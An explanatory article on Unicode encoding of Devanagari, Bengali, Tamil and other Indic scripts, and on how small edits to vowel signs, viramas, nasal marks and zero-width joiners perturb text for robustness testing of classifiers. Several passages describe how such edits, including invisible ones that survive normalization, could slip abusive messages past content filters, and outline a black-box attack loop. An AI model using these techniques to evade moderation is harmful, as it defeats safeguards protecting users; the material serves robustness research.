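# Vowel-sign, conjunct and nukta perturbations in Devanagari and other Indic scripts

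## How Indic scripts build syllables and how Unicode stores them

Vowel-sign, conjunct and nukta perturbations are small edits to the marks that surround a consonant in Devanagari, Bengali and related South Asian scripts. Researchers use them to test whether a text classifier, a program that labels text as, for example, "abusive" or "harmless", assigns the same label when the spelling changes slightly. An attacker could use the same edits to get a message past a filter. Some of them look like ordinary typing mistakes. Others change nothing on the screen, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, sometimes has more than one way to store the same written form.

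Indic scripts descend from Brahmi, which scribes used for royal inscriptions in India in the third century BCE. Devanagari is the most widespread of them. Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and Sanskrit all use it, and Ishida (2026), in *Devanagari (Hindi) Orthography Notes*, puts the total at almost 200 languages.

### The parts of a syllable

Devanagari is an abugida, a script in which each consonant letter includes a vowel, usually a short *a*. The letter क is therefore read *ka*, not *k*. The Unicode Consortium calls this built-in vowel the inherent vowel, and writers add a mark only to replace or cancel it. The table shows how added marks change क. Numbers beginning with U+ are code points, the hexadecimal numbers that Unicode assigns to characters.

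| Written | Reads | Stored as | Added to the consonant |
|---|---|---|---|
| क | ka | U+0915 | nothing |
| का | kā | U+0915 U+093E | vowel sign, at the right |
| कि | ki | U+0915 U+093F | vowel sign, at the left |
| क् | k | U+0915 U+094D | virama |
| क्ष | kṣa | U+0915 U+094D U+0937 | virama and a second consonant |
| क़ | qa | U+0915 U+093C | nukta |
| कं | ka + nasal | U+0915 U+0902 | anusvara |

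A vowel sign (matra) replaces a consonant's inherent vowel. By Ishida's count, Hindi has eleven vowel signs, plus one for the syllabic *r* of Sanskrit words. They sit above, below or to the right of the consonant, except for one that sits to the left. A vowel sign cannot stand alone, so a syllable that begins with a vowel needs a separate character, an independent vowel letter. For example, नई (*naī*, "new") has the independent letter ई after न, while नी (*nī*) has the vowel sign ी attached to न.

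The virama, called halant in Hindi, cancels a consonant's inherent vowel. Readers seldom see it, because when another consonant follows, the two usually join into a conjunct that doesn't show the virama. Sometimes the first consonant loses its vertical stem and attaches to the second (a half-form), and sometimes the second is written below the first. In a few conjuncts, such as क्ष, the parts fuse into a shape in which a beginner could not recognize them. The letter *r* instead becomes a small hook above its neighbour or a stroke below it.

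Hindi also drops inherent vowels in speech without marking the loss. The word समझ reads *samajh*, but समझा reads *samjhā*. According to Ishida, the second-to-last vowel usually falls silent in a word of three or more syllables that ends in a vowel other than the inherent one. This matters when editing viramas because the spelling does not mark every missing vowel, and readers are used to working out which vowels are silent.

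The nukta is a dot placed under a letter to make a different letter. It turns ज (*ja*) into ज़ (*za*) and फ (*pha*) into फ़ (*fa*), and it mostly marks sounds that came into Hindi with Persian, Arabic and English words. Unicode stores it immediately after its consonant, before any virama or vowel sign.

The nasal marks are the anusvara, a dot above the line that stands for a nasal consonant before another consonant, and the candrabindu, a dot in a crescent that marks a nasal vowel. Hindi spelling varies in its use of both. "Snake" can be written साँप or सांप, and "Hindi" can be written हिन्दी or हिंदी. The Hindi text given to a classifier therefore contains variant spellings that no attacker introduced.

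The Bureau of Indian Standards' *AKSHAR* (2025), a draft released for public comment that August, summarizes this structure as a formula for Hindi. A consonant syllable may start with up to four consonants, each followed by a virama. These are followed by one consonant without a virama, at most one vowel sign, and at most one nasal mark or visarga (a sign for a final breath), in that order. Seven consonants may take a nukta, wherever they appear in the syllable.

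### One word in six code points

The word हिन्दी contains most of this. Unicode stores it as six characters:

| Position | Code point | Character | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+0939 | ह | consonant *ha* |
| 2 | U+093F | ि | vowel sign *i* |
| 3 | U+0928 | न | consonant *na* |
| 4 | U+094D | ् | virama |
| 5 | U+0926 | द | consonant *da* |
| 6 | U+0940 | ी | vowel sign *ī* |

The stored sequence follows the order of the sounds: *h*, *i*, *n*, no vowel, *d*, *ī*. On the page, from left to right, the vowel sign *i* comes first, followed by ह, a half-form of न, द and the long *ī*. The virama is visible only as the missing stem of the न. The word has two written syllables, हि and न्दी, so the *n* is written with the second syllable, although a speaker would hear it at the end of the first, *hin*.

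So the syllable that a reader perceives is larger than the code point that the computer stores. In the Firefox, Chrome and Safari versions that Ishida tested, the cursor moves over a whole conjunct syllable at once, but the backspace key deletes one code point at a time. Pressing it once at the end of हिन्दी deletes only the final vowel sign and leaves हिन्द. Pressing it again deletes द, and the virama becomes visible because it no longer joins two consonants. Someone typing quickly can easily lose or swap a single mark, which is one reason that a deliberate edit to one mark can look like a typing mistake.

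### From code points to shapes

A shaping engine turns the stored sequence into the drawn one. *Shaping concepts*, from the manual of the widely used open-source engine HarfBuzz, describes shaping as converting a run of code points into a correct two-dimensional arrangement of glyphs (the shapes in a font). For English, the engine does little more than place letters one after another according to their widths. Microsoft's *Developing OpenType Fonts for Devanagari Script* describes the extra work that Devanagari requires, in a model that goes back to 2005. The engine divides the text into syllables, reorders the characters within each, substitutes glyphs according to rules in the font, and positions them.

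The engine first splits हिन्दी into the syllables हि and न्दी. In हि, it moves the vowel sign U+093F in front of the consonant. In न्दी, it searches backwards from the end of the syllable for the base, the consonant that keeps its full shape, and finds द. The font then supplies a half-form for न plus virama, and the sign for *ī* stays on the right. Replacing that one code point with the sign for short *i* would move the vowel sign to the left of both consonants, giving हिन्दि.

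How a consonant cluster looks depends largely on the font. Microsoft's engine decides whether a consonant has a half-form by applying the font's half-form rule to the consonant plus a virama and checking whether the result is a single glyph. If the font lacks a conjunct, the Unicode Consortium prescribes half-forms, or a visible virama if those are missing too. In Ishida's example, the font Tiro Hindi draws the cluster ङ्ख as a conjunct, while Noto Serif Devanagari draws the same stored text as two separate letters with a virama under the first. Tiro Hindi puts the vowel sign *i* before the whole cluster, and Noto Serif Devanagari puts it between the two letters.

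Many shaping engines check each syllable and insert a dotted circle where a mark appears in a position they do not allow, so a careless edit to the marks tends to be visible. Engines' rules differ, though, so a sequence that looks broken in one program may look normal in another.

### What the scripts share

Unicode's layout for Devanagari comes from the 1988 edition of ISCII, the Indian Script Code for Information Interchange. Unicode uses the same layout for Bengali, Gurmukhi, Gujarati, Oriya, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, so corresponding characters occupy the same relative position in each script's block.

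| Script | *ka* | Vowel sign *i* | Virama and its local name | Usual look of a consonant cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | U+0915 | U+093F | U+094D, halant | conjunct |
| Bengali | U+0995 | U+09BF | U+09CD, hasant | conjunct |
| Tamil | U+0B95 | U+0BBF | U+0BCD, puḷḷi | separate letters, visible dot |
| Malayalam | U+0D15 | U+0D3F | U+0D4D, candrakkala | conjunct |

Each Bengali code point is the corresponding Devanagari one plus 128 (80 in hexadecimal). A program that swaps vowel signs or deletes viramas in Hindi text can therefore do the same in Bengali by adding 128, except where a script lacks a letter. The effect on the reader does not carry over, however. The Unicode Consortium warns implementers not to assume that the South Indian scripts are displayed the way Devanagari is.

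Tamil has very few conjuncts and normally displays the virama as a dot above the consonant. Deleting a Tamil virama removes only the dot, whereas deleting the one in हिन्दी splits the conjunct न्द into separate letters.

Bengali and Tamil have two-part vowel signs, which Devanagari lacks. The Bengali sign for *o* (U+09CB) is one character, but its halves appear on either side of the consonant. The Tamil counterpart, U+0BCA, can also be stored as two code points, one for each half, which Unicode treats as equivalent. Two-part vowel signs can therefore be stored in two ways that look the same.

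Malayalam has chillu letters, special forms of consonants without a vowel. Before Unicode 5.1, software stored a chillu as a consonant, a virama and a zero-width joiner, an invisible character that affects how its neighbours connect. Each chillu has since had its own code point, but the Unicode Consortium tells implementers to expect both encodings in real data. Malayalam also allows a virama after a vowel sign, as in one spelling of its word for milk. The Indian draft for Hindi lists that order as invalid, so a spelling check based on the Hindi rule would reject valid Malayalam text.

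### Visible and invisible perturbations

An adversarial text perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a model switch from the right answer to a wrong one, although a human reader would still give the right one. The condition about readers is hard to meet in Indic scripts because changing one vowel sign can produce a different word, as with कम (*kam*, "less") and काम (*kām*, "work"). A model that changes its answer after such a swap may have read the new word correctly.

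In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's output, a label or perhaps a score. Attackers commonly delete each word in turn, find the one whose deletion most lowers the score for the correct label, and try edits to that word until the label changes or they run out of attempts. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters to choose the edit.

Edits to Indic marks fall into three cases, according to whether a reader can see them and whether software can undo them mechanically.

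A visible edit changes the spelling, as when हिन्दी becomes हिन्दि or हिनदी. The second form lacks the virama, but by Ishida's rule for silent vowels a Hindi speaker would probably still pronounce it *hindī*. Unicode does not link the altered word to the original, and only a program with some knowledge of Hindi could repair it.

Some invisible edits replace one encoding of a letter with another that Unicode treats as the same text, a relation it calls canonical equivalence. The Bureau of Indian Standards illustrates this with पेड़ ("tree"), whose last letter can be stored as the single code point U+095C or as the pair U+0921 U+093C, a consonant and a nukta. Normalization converts equivalent sequences to one standard form, which in this case is the pair. A system that normalizes its input before the model reads it therefore removes the edit.

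The third case is an invisible edit that normalization leaves in place. The independent vowel आ is U+0906, but the letter अ (U+0905) followed by the vowel sign U+093E usually looks the same. The Unicode Consortium puts the two-character version in a column headed "Do Not Use", but the two are not canonically equivalent, so software treats them as different text. Adding a joiner can also be invisible. A zero-width joiner after a virama produces a half-form, which most fonts already draw in हिन्दी. The joiner therefore lengthens the word from six code points to seven without changing how it looks in those fonts, and normalization does not remove it. For this reason, the Bureau tells developers in its draft to ignore joiners in Hindi when they search or index text.

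In क्ष, a zero-width joiner splits the fused conjunct into a half-form and a full letter. Any reader of Hindi would notice this, even though the word is still spelled with the same consonants. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two consonants apart and exposes the virama. This is conspicuous in a font that has the conjunct, but changes nothing in a font that lacks it, because the virama was already showing. Whether an edit is invisible therefore depends partly on the reader's font, so a check on one screen may not hold for others.

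## Changing the vowel signs

The simplest visible edits change a single mark and leave every consonant in place. The table shows four of these edits on the Hindi word किताब (*kitāb*, "book"). The fifth exchanges the two nasal marks, so the last two rows use साँप (*sā̃p*, "snake"), which contains one of them.

| Edit | Written | Reads | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | किताब | kitāb | U+0915 U+093F U+0924 U+093E U+092C |
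| short sign becomes its long partner | कीताब | kītāb | U+0915 U+0940 U+0924 U+093E U+092C |
| sign becomes an unrelated vowel | कुताब | kutāb | U+0915 U+0941 U+0924 U+093E U+092C |
| sign deleted | कताब | katāb | U+0915 U+0924 U+093E U+092C |
| sign added | किताबा | kitābā | U+0915 U+093F U+0924 U+093E U+092C U+093E |
| none | साँप | sā̃p | U+0938 U+093E U+0901 U+092A |
| candrabindu becomes anusvara | सांप | sā̃p | U+0938 U+093E U+0902 U+092A |

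### What a reader sees and hears

In कीताब, written for किताब (*kitāb*, "book"), the vowel sign stands to the right of क instead of the left, which a careful reader will notice. The sound hardly changes, and Hindi has no word *kītāb*, so the reader takes it for a misspelling and carries on. Swapping short and long *u* is harder to spot because both signs normally sit under the consonant. According to r12a, Ishida's website of notes on scripts, the two signs take unusual shapes after र (*ra*). They attach to the side of the letter, and रुपया (*rupayā*, "rupee") differs from the misspelling रूपया only by a small curl.

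Unicode gives these partners consecutive numbers, U+093F and U+0940 for *i* and U+0941 and U+0942 for *u*, so a program can swap them by adding or subtracting one. But short *a* is the inherent vowel and has no sign, so lengthening it means adding U+093E, and shortening long *a* means deleting that sign. The short and long forms of *a* differ in quality as well as length, which makes the change easier to hear.

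Substituting an unrelated vowel changes the sound more than substituting a related one. In कुताब, for किताब (*kitāb*, "book"), the other vowel and all three consonants remain, and a sentence about reading or buying a book would make the word clear. Short words leave the reader fewer clues. One edit turns दिल (*dil*, "heart") into दाल (*dāl*, "lentils"), and another turns it into दल (*dal*, "party" or "group"). Some unrelated signs also look alike. The signs for *e* and *ai* differ by one stroke above the line, as in मेल (*mel*, "agreement") and मैल (*mail*, "dirt"). English loanwords such as कॉमेडी ("comedy") have their own sign, U+0949, and replacing it with U+093E removes only a small crescent.

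Deleting a vowel sign restores the consonant's inherent vowel in writing. कताब, for example, has a short *a* where किताब has an *i*. At the end of a Hindi word, however, the inherent vowel is usually silent, so deleting the sign there removes a syllable from the spoken word. पानी (*pānī*, "water") becomes पान (*pān*, "betel leaf").

Bengali's inherent vowel sounds closer to *o* than to *a*, which affects whether a reader can hear that a vowel sign has been deleted. Deleting U+09BE from কাল (*kāl*, "tomorrow" or "yesterday") produces a different-sounding word, কল (*kol*, "machine" or "tap"). But deleting the final U+09CB from ভালো (*bhālo*, "good") produces ভাল, an alternative spelling with the same pronunciation. In *Understanding Learners’ Inconsistencies with the ‘O’ Vowel and ‘O-Kar’ in Bangla Language*, Ahsan and Islam (2025) found that learners use this sign, the *o-kar*, inconsistently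 in every position in the word, and they attribute some of the difficulty to the sign being optional. Its deletion is therefore likely to go unnoticed.

Adding a sign has the opposite effect. In किताबा, the silent final vowel becomes a long, audible one, and the reader sees a familiar word with an extra stroke. Adding a sign can also silence a vowel elsewhere in the word, as when समझ (*samajh*) becomes समझा (*samjhā*). It only works on a consonant without a sign, since a second sign tends to produce a dotted circle or, with some pairs, a look-alike of another vowel.

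Exchanging the nasal marks in साँप gives सांप, which loses only the crescent, and a Hindi reader will probably not see this as an edit. Printers already simplify the candrabindu to a dot when a vowel sign rises above the headline, as in हैं ("are"). Ishida accepts both spellings, but *Spelling Mistakes (Consonants & Suffixes)* (Kumar 2011), a lesson for learners, lists the dot as a common mistake, as in आंख for आँख ("eye") and दांत for दाँत ("teeth"). The exchange is easy to notice in Bengali, where the anusvara is a separate sign after the letter and sounds like *ng*, so চাঁদ (*cā̃d*, "moon") would become চাংদ (*cāṅd*).

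### Short and long vowels in ordinary spelling

Of these edits, swapping a short sign for its long partner is the obvious choice for fooling a classifier without bothering readers. Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, attacked classifiers in twelve Indian languages. Their three sound-based edits were this swap, exchanging consonants formed at the same place in the mouth, and exchanging one *s*-like letter for another. They chose the vowel swap because the two sounds differ mainly in length, and they add that some pairs differ by only a few strokes. Together, the sound-based edits lowered the accuracy of all four models in their main tests.

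The other attraction of changing vowel signs is that people make the same mistakes by accident. A filter that treated every wrong vowel length as a sign of evasion would flag many writers who had only misspelled a word. Bhattacharyya, Karthika and colleagues (2025) collected essays in five Indian languages under exam conditions to test grammar-correction systems, as described in *Findings of the IndicGEC and IndicWG Shared Task at BHASHA 2025*. Their sample Hindi error is सिमित (*simit*) for सीमित (*sīmit*, "limited"), with a short vowel sign in place of a long one. Their Telugu sample lengthens a final *a*, which means adding a sign, and their Malayalam sample leaves out the sign for *e*.

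Part of the cause is that long and short vowels sound identical at the end of a Hindi word except in careful, educated speech, as Bhide, Perfetti and colleagues (2021) note in *Spelling Challenges in Hindi*, citing an earlier description of the language. By that account, हिन्दी and हिन्दि sound the same in everyday conversation. Keyboards may also contribute. *Nature of Malayalam spelling mistakes* (thottingal.in) points out that many input tools place the short and long forms on very close keystrokes, so a typing slip can produce the error even when the writer knows the spelling.

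It is less clear how often writers confuse short and long vowels. Bhide and colleagues cite earlier research in which children wrote पुलीस for पुलिस ("police") and पुजा for पूजा ("prayer"). They analysed data from 70 girls aged eight to ten at a school in Bangalore who were learning Hindi as an additional language. In a phone game, each girl heard a word and built it from written syllables, and the wrong options usually included one with the vowel of the other length. The girls often chose the long *i* in चिकित्सक (*cikitsak*, "physician"), which has two short ones, and made similar mistakes in four more of the nine hardest words.

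But the researchers found no effect of vowel length on the number of taps a word needed in their statistical model of the whole game. They suggest that a few children may have made most of the mistakes. None of the girls spoke Hindi at home, and the game could record only the errors that its options allowed, so the study is weak evidence about adult native writers.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Bangla Grammar Error Correction*, Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya (2025) asked 51 native Bengali speakers to write timed essays by hand. Three language experts marked the 2,576 sentences and found 1,358 errors, of which 851 were spelling errors. More than 45% of the spelling errors came from confusing consonants that sound alike, such as the two letters for *n* or the three for *s*. The other spelling errors, fewer than 470, include any in vowel length, for which there is no separate count.

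Hindi also seems to have no separate count of vowel-length errors, so the claim that short-long errors are common rests only on examples and on how the languages sound. In Bengali, an attacker who wanted an edit to pass as an honest mistake might do better to change consonants. The essays are handwritten, so they contain no keyboard slips, and the proportions of errors in typed messages could differ.

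### When the edit makes another word

All of this assumes that the reader recovers the original word. But the edited form is often another real word, and the reader may then recover the wrong one.

| Pair | Meanings | Code points exchanged | Difference in sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi कि / की | "that" / "of" | U+093F / U+0940 | none in ordinary speech |
| Hindi दिन / दीन | "day" / "poor" | U+093F / U+0940 | vowel length |
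| Hindi हँस / हंस | "laugh" / "swan" | U+0901 / U+0902 | nasal vowel / vowel and *n* |
| Bengali কি / কী | "whether" / "what" | U+09BF / U+09C0 | none |
| Bengali দিন / দীন | "day" / "poor" | U+09BF / U+09C0 | none |

Readers can usually tell कि from की by the grammar. कि introduces a clause and की links a noun to a feminine noun after it, so one is rarely grammatical where the other belongs. Grammar often clarifies हंस too. Hindi writers often use the dot for the crescent, so readers already expect हंस to mean "laugh" sometimes, and in वह हंस रहा है ("he is laughing") the surrounding verb forms show that it can't mean the bird.

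दिन ("day") and दीन ("poor") are less safe to swap. Both can stand before a noun or alone, so a reader who sees दीन has no reason to think the writer meant "day" unless "poor" makes no sense in the sentence. In Bengali the same pair sounds identical because speech does not distinguish long from short *i*, so sounding the words out does not help.

In the Bengali essays, 174 of the 851 spelling errors, about a fifth, produced another dictionary word. Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya call the confusion of কি and কী the most significant of these.

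If a vowel swap turns दिन into दीन, a different real word, a classifier test would count a correct reading of the new word as a failure. Ghosh and colleagues guarded against changes of meaning with automatic scores that compared the original and altered sentences by meaning, shared characters and pronunciation. The last two scores would barely change for दीन, which differs from दिन in one character and slightly in sound. The meaning scores might fall, but they compare whole sentences, in which a single changed word may have little effect. A dictionary lookup would at least separate the edits that make non-words from those that make real words, and a native speaker could then judge the second group.

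### How the options differ by script

The same swap looks different from one script to the next because the scripts put their signs in different places. Devanagari has one left-hand sign, the short *i*, while Telugu and Kannada have none, and Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam have as many as three, by the Unicode Consortium's count. Lengthening *i* in Hindi or Bengali therefore moves the mark from the left of the consonant to the right, as in कि and की or কি and কী. In Telugu both forms sit on top of the letter (కి and కీ) and differ by a small loop, so the change is subtler than in Hindi, where a reader might notice that the mark has moved.

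An attacker can also replace a two-part vowel sign with a sign that looks like one of its halves. The left half of the Bengali sign for *o* has the shape of the sign for *e*, and the right half has the shape of the sign for *ā*. Replacing U+09CB with U+09C7 in বোন (*bon*, "sister") gives বেন (*ben*), which is not a word, while replacing it with U+09BE gives the real word বান (*bān*, "flood"). In both cases the attacker substitutes one code point for another, but the reader sees half of the vowel sign disappear.

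Tamil and Malayalam also distinguish short and long *e* and *o*, so a length swap can change these vowels too, whereas ordinary Hindi spelling has only one of each. The Malayalam word for "sometimes" is ചിലപ്പോൾ (*cilappōḷ*), and thottingal.in gives ചിലപ്പൊൾ (*cilappoḷ*), with U+0D4A in place of U+0D4B, as an example of the confusion that local dialect can cause. In Tamil, replacing U+0BCA with U+0BCB turns கொடு (*koṭu*, "give") into கோடு (*kōṭu*, "line"). The two signs differ only by a loop in the left half.

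Vowels matter more to an attacker in Tamil because the script has so few consonants to swap. Hindi has four letters for the *k* sounds, क, ख, ग and घ (*ka*, *kha*, *ga*, *gha*), and a matching set of four for each of four other places in the mouth where consonants are formed. Tamil writes all four *k* sounds with the single letter க, and readers infer the sound from its position in the word. Ghosh and colleagues' consonant edit replaces a letter with another from the same set, so it has almost no options in Tamil beyond the similar *n*, *r* and *l* letters and a few letters borrowed for foreign words. Tamil also has no nukta of the Hindi kind and very few conjuncts, so most of the other edits to marks are unavailable too.

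The remaining choice is awkward because vowel length distinguishes many Tamil words. Adding U+0BBE turns கல் (*kal*, "stone") into கால் (*kāl*, "leg") and படம் (*paṭam*, "picture") into பாடம் (*pāṭam*, "lesson"). When a classifier's accuracy drops after vowel edits, the drop is therefore more likely in Tamil than in Hindi to include sentences whose meaning changed.

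## Breaking and reordering conjuncts

Hindi and Bengali routinely join consonants, while Tamil seldom does. Every join depends on a single stored character, the virama. An attacker can delete or move the virama, or change the letters on either side of it.

### How a font draws a conjunct

The Unicode Consortium calls a consonant "dead" when a virama follows it and "live" when none does. A cluster is one or more dead consonants followed by a live one, so प्स्य (*psya*) has three consonants and two viramas. A good font may contain hundreds of conjunct shapes, but Unicode gives none of them a code point. The stored text contains only the letters and the viramas.

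The engine shows the virama only when the font has neither the conjunct nor the half-forms. Letters without a vertical stem often have no half-form, and Ishida estimates that only about two thirds of Devanagari consonants have a stem. ट (*ṭa*) has no stem, so खट्टा (*khaṭṭā*, "sour") appears with either one ट on top of the other or a virama under the first. The default font of Ishida's web page cannot join the ट and व of रीट्वीट (*rīṭvīṭ*, "retweet"), so readers there see the virama.

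The Indian government's standard for Hindi spelling, the Central Hindi Directorate's *देवनागरी लिपि एवं हिंदी वर्तनी का मानकीकरण* (2024), prescribes a visible virama after letters such as ट, ड and ह, as in लट्टू (*laṭṭū*, "spinning top") and चिह्न (*cihn*, "sign"). Stacked shapes are preferred in Marathi, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Devanāgarī Script Behaviour for Hindi* (2024), another draft for public comment. A visible virama is therefore poor evidence that somebody has tampered with a text.

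The table shows the main edits on three Hindi words.

| Edit | Written | Reads | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | हिन्दी | hindī | U+0939 U+093F U+0928 U+094D U+0926 U+0940 |
| virama deleted | हिनदी | hindī, probably | U+0939 U+093F U+0928 U+0926 U+0940 |
| nasal and virama become anusvara | हिंदी | hindī | U+0939 U+093F U+0902 U+0926 U+0940 |
| none | चिह्न | cihn | U+091A U+093F U+0939 U+094D U+0928 |
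| joined consonants swapped | चिन्ह | cinh | U+091A U+093F U+0928 U+094D U+0939 |
| none | बच्चा | baccā | U+092C U+091A U+094D U+091A U+093E |
| doubled consonant reduced | बचा | bacā | U+092C U+091A U+093E |

### Deleting the virama

Deleting the virama from हिन्दी restores the stem of न, which adds one vertical stroke. The rule for silent vowels makes *hindī* the likely reading, but Ishida notes that the rule has exceptions. It also does not cover two-syllable words or words that end in the inherent vowel. In those words, the deletion adds a vowel that the reader will pronounce. क्या (*kyā*, "what") becomes कया (*kayā*), and दोस्त (*dost*, "friend") becomes दोसत (*dosat*).

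How much the shape changes depends on the conjunct. छ्ग differs so little from छग that Ishida has to highlight the difference for his readers. Deleting the virama from क्षमा (*kṣamā*, "forgiveness") changes the shape much more, because two separate letters replace the fused form, giving कषमा.

Deleting a virama sometimes produces a spelling that Hindi writers already use. Both गर्मी and गरमी are common for "heat", and धरम (*dharam*) is a colloquial form of धर्म (*dharm*, "religion"). The Central Hindi Directorate drops the word-final virama from Sanskrit words such as महान ("great") but keeps it in अर्थात् ("that is"). Deleting it from अर्थात् breaks the official rule but doesn't change the pronunciation, since a final inherent vowel is normally silent.

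### Swapping the joined consonants

Swapping the consonants on either side of a virama changes the order of the sounds. In चिह्न, the swap produces a very common misspelling. The standard spelling has *h* before *n*, but many Hindi speakers pronounce the *n* first and write चिन्ह. A Bureau of Indian Standards draft romanizes the word as *chihna* in most of its punctuation names but as *chinha* in one, and it links to a Hindi Wikipedia page with चिन्ह in its title. This evidence is only incidental, but it suggests that a reader would hardly notice the swap.

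Most swaps have no such history. For example, पुस्तक (*pustak*, "book") becomes पुत्सक (*putsak*), which is not a word. Both letters stay recognizable. The original has a half-form of स before a full त, and the altered word has a half-form of त before a full स. Someone reading quickly could plausibly take this for a typo.

Swaps involving र (*ra*) look different because the shape of र depends on which side of the virama it stands. In धर्म, र comes before the other consonant, so the engine draws it as a hook above the म. Swapping the two letters gives धम्र (*dhamra*), where र comes second and appears as a short slanting stroke at the lower left of the म. The म keeps its full shape in both words, and neither word shows an ordinary र. The reader sees a mark above the line vanish and a different mark appear below it, rather than two letters trading places.

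| Word | Stored as | How र appears |
|---|---|---|
| धर्म | U+0927 U+0930 U+094D U+092E | hook above म |
| धम्र | U+0927 U+092E U+094D U+0930 | stroke at the lower left of म |

When a vowel sign with a vertical line follows the cluster, the hook sits above that line. In पार्टी (*pārṭī*, "party"), the hook therefore sits over the final *ī*, to the right of the ट, although speakers pronounce the *r* before the *ṭ*. The swapped form पाट्री has no hook, but has a small upside-down v under the ट.

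Moving the virama can do more damage than moving the consonants. The Directorate uses कर्म (*karm*, "deed") and क्रम (*kram*, "order") to illustrate the two shapes of र. Their stored forms differ only in the order of U+0930 and U+094D. A program that swaps adjacent characters at random will sometimes make this kind of change, and both words are common enough that a reader has no reason to suspect a mistake.

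### Reducing a doubled consonant

A long consonant in Hindi is written as a conjunct of the letter with itself. Reducing बच्चा (*baccā*, "child") to a single च deletes two code points, a consonant and the virama, and gives बचा (*bacā*, "was left" or "survived"). Deleting only the virama gives बचचा, which looks odd but should still sound like *baccā* once the reader drops the vowel between the two consonants. Some ordinary Hindi words are spelled this way, such as बनना (*bannā*, "to become"), where the two *n*s are separate letters because one belongs to the verb and the other to its ending. Deleting only the virama therefore changes the look of the word more than deleting both code points does, but its meaning less.

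Reducing other doubled consonants sometimes produces a real word. दिल्ली (*dillī*, "Delhi") becomes दिली (*dilī*, "heartfelt"), but कुत्ता (*kuttā*, "dog") becomes कुता, which is not a word. A program that looks for a letter, a virama and the same letter again will miss अच्छा (*acchā*, "good"), because Hindi writes a long *ch* as च followed by छ.

Shortening a long consonant is simpler in Punjabi. Its script, Gurmukhi, has a sign called addak (U+0A71) that marks the next consonant as long, as in ਪੱਗ (*pagg*, "turban"). Removing that one code point shortens the consonant, and there is no conjunct to break.

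### Two ways to write a nasal

Devanagari has a nasal letter for each of the five places in the mouth where Hindi forms its main consonants. Before one of these consonants, writers can use either the matching nasal letter with a virama or the anusvara.

| Nasal letter and virama | Anusvara | Reads | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| गङ्गा | गंगा | gaṅgā | Ganges |
| चञ्चल | चंचल | cañcal | restless |
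| पण्डित | पंडित | paṇḍit | scholar |
| हिन्दी | हिंदी | hindī | Hindi |
| सम्पादक | संपादक | sampādak | editor |

The Directorate tells writers to use the anusvara in all these cases for uniformity, so changing हिन्दी to हिंदी moves a text towards the official spelling. The reverse change can produce an unusual spelling. Ishida says that पंजाब ("Punjab") is much more common than पञ्जाब, though both are possible, so the second form is probably much rarer in a model's training data.

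A program can make the first change without any knowledge of Hindi by replacing the nasal letter and its virama with U+0902. Reversing the change requires choosing the nasal that matches the next consonant. Both directions also need exceptions, because the Directorate does not allow the anusvara when the nasal is doubled, as in अन्न (*ann*, "grain"), or when it stands before a consonant outside its own set, as in अन्य (*anya*, "other"). Replacing the nasal in these words would produce the misspellings अंन and अंय.

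Odia also allows either a nasal conjunct or an anusvara, as in ଅଙ୍କ and ଅଂକ (*aṅka*). In Bengali the anusvara sounds like *ng*, so replacing the *n* of হিন্দি (*hindi*) with it gives হিংদি (*hingdi*), which Bengali writers would not accept as the same word.

### What the joiners do

After a virama, the zero-width joiner (ZWJ) is used to display a half-form, and the zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) to display a visible virama. The conjunct क्ष can therefore be written in three ways, all read as *kṣa*.

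| Stored as | Written | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| U+0915 U+094D U+0937 | क्ष | one fused shape |
| U+0915 U+094D U+200D U+0937 | क्‍ष | half-form of क, then full ष |
| U+0915 U+094D U+200C U+0937 | क्‌ष | full क with a virama, then full ष |

These forms appear when the font has all the necessary shapes. If a font has no half-form for a letter, the Unicode Consortium prescribes a visible virama with ZWJ as well, so ZWJ and ZWNJ look the same.

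A ZWNJ can also move a vowel sign. In शक्ति (*śakti*, "power"), the sign for short *i* stands to the left of the whole cluster क्त. Adding a ZWNJ after the virama breaks the conjunct, makes the virama visible and puts the vowel sign between the two consonants (शक्‌ति), but the word is still read *śakti*.

Removing a joiner can change a word's meaning. In Marathi, an *r* before another consonant sometimes takes a shape called the eyelash instead of the hook, and one way to encode it is र, virama, ZWJ. Ishida's example is दर्‍या (*daryā*, "valleys"). Without the joiner, the eyelash turns back into the hook and the word becomes दर्या, which means "sea".

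### Bengali conjuncts and the hasanta

Bengali builds conjuncts in the same way with its own virama, the hasanta (U+09CD). In স্কুল (*skul*, "school"), a hasanta joins স and ক into the conjunct স্ক. Deleting it leaves সকুল, in which the two letters are separate and স regains its inherent vowel in writing.

Readers are less likely to recover the word when the conjunct has a sound of its own. Hindi speakers can sound out कषमा and arrive close to क्षमा. In Bengali, however, ক্ষ is usually pronounced like *kh*, and many people treat it as a separate letter. Without its hasanta, ক্ষমা (*khoma*, "forgiveness") becomes কষমা, which begins with a plain *k* and then an *sh*, so saying it aloud gives a reader little help.

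The letter ত (*ta*) offers more choices, because Bengali has a special vowelless form of it, khanda ta (ৎ, U+09CE). The Unicode Consortium describes three ways of showing a double *t*:

- ত্ত, stored as U+09A4 U+09CD U+09A4, normally a single fused shape
- ত্‌ত, with a ZWNJ after the hasanta, which stays visible
- ৎত, stored as U+09CE U+09A4, with no hasanta

An attacker could write উত্তর (*uttor*, "answer") as উৎতর without changing its sound. A Bengali reader would still see a spelling mistake, because ordinary spelling does not put khanda ta before another ত.

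Bengali spelling also depends on joiners. When য (*ya*) follows another consonant in a cluster, it takes a special shape called ya-phalaa. After র (*ra*), the cluster is ambiguous, because র could instead become a hook over the য. In Unicode, a ZWJ between র and the hasanta selects the ya-phalaa, as in র‍্যাশ (*ræsh*, "rash"). Deleting the ZWJ gives র্যাশ, with a hook above the য, which a reader would notice.

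### Spelling variants, misspellings and other words

हिंदी is a correct spelling of हिन्दी, and millions of people use it. Changing हिन्दी to हिंदी still fits the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation if the classifier then gives a wrong label. A classifier whose label depends on this choice also fails on normal text, without an attacker.

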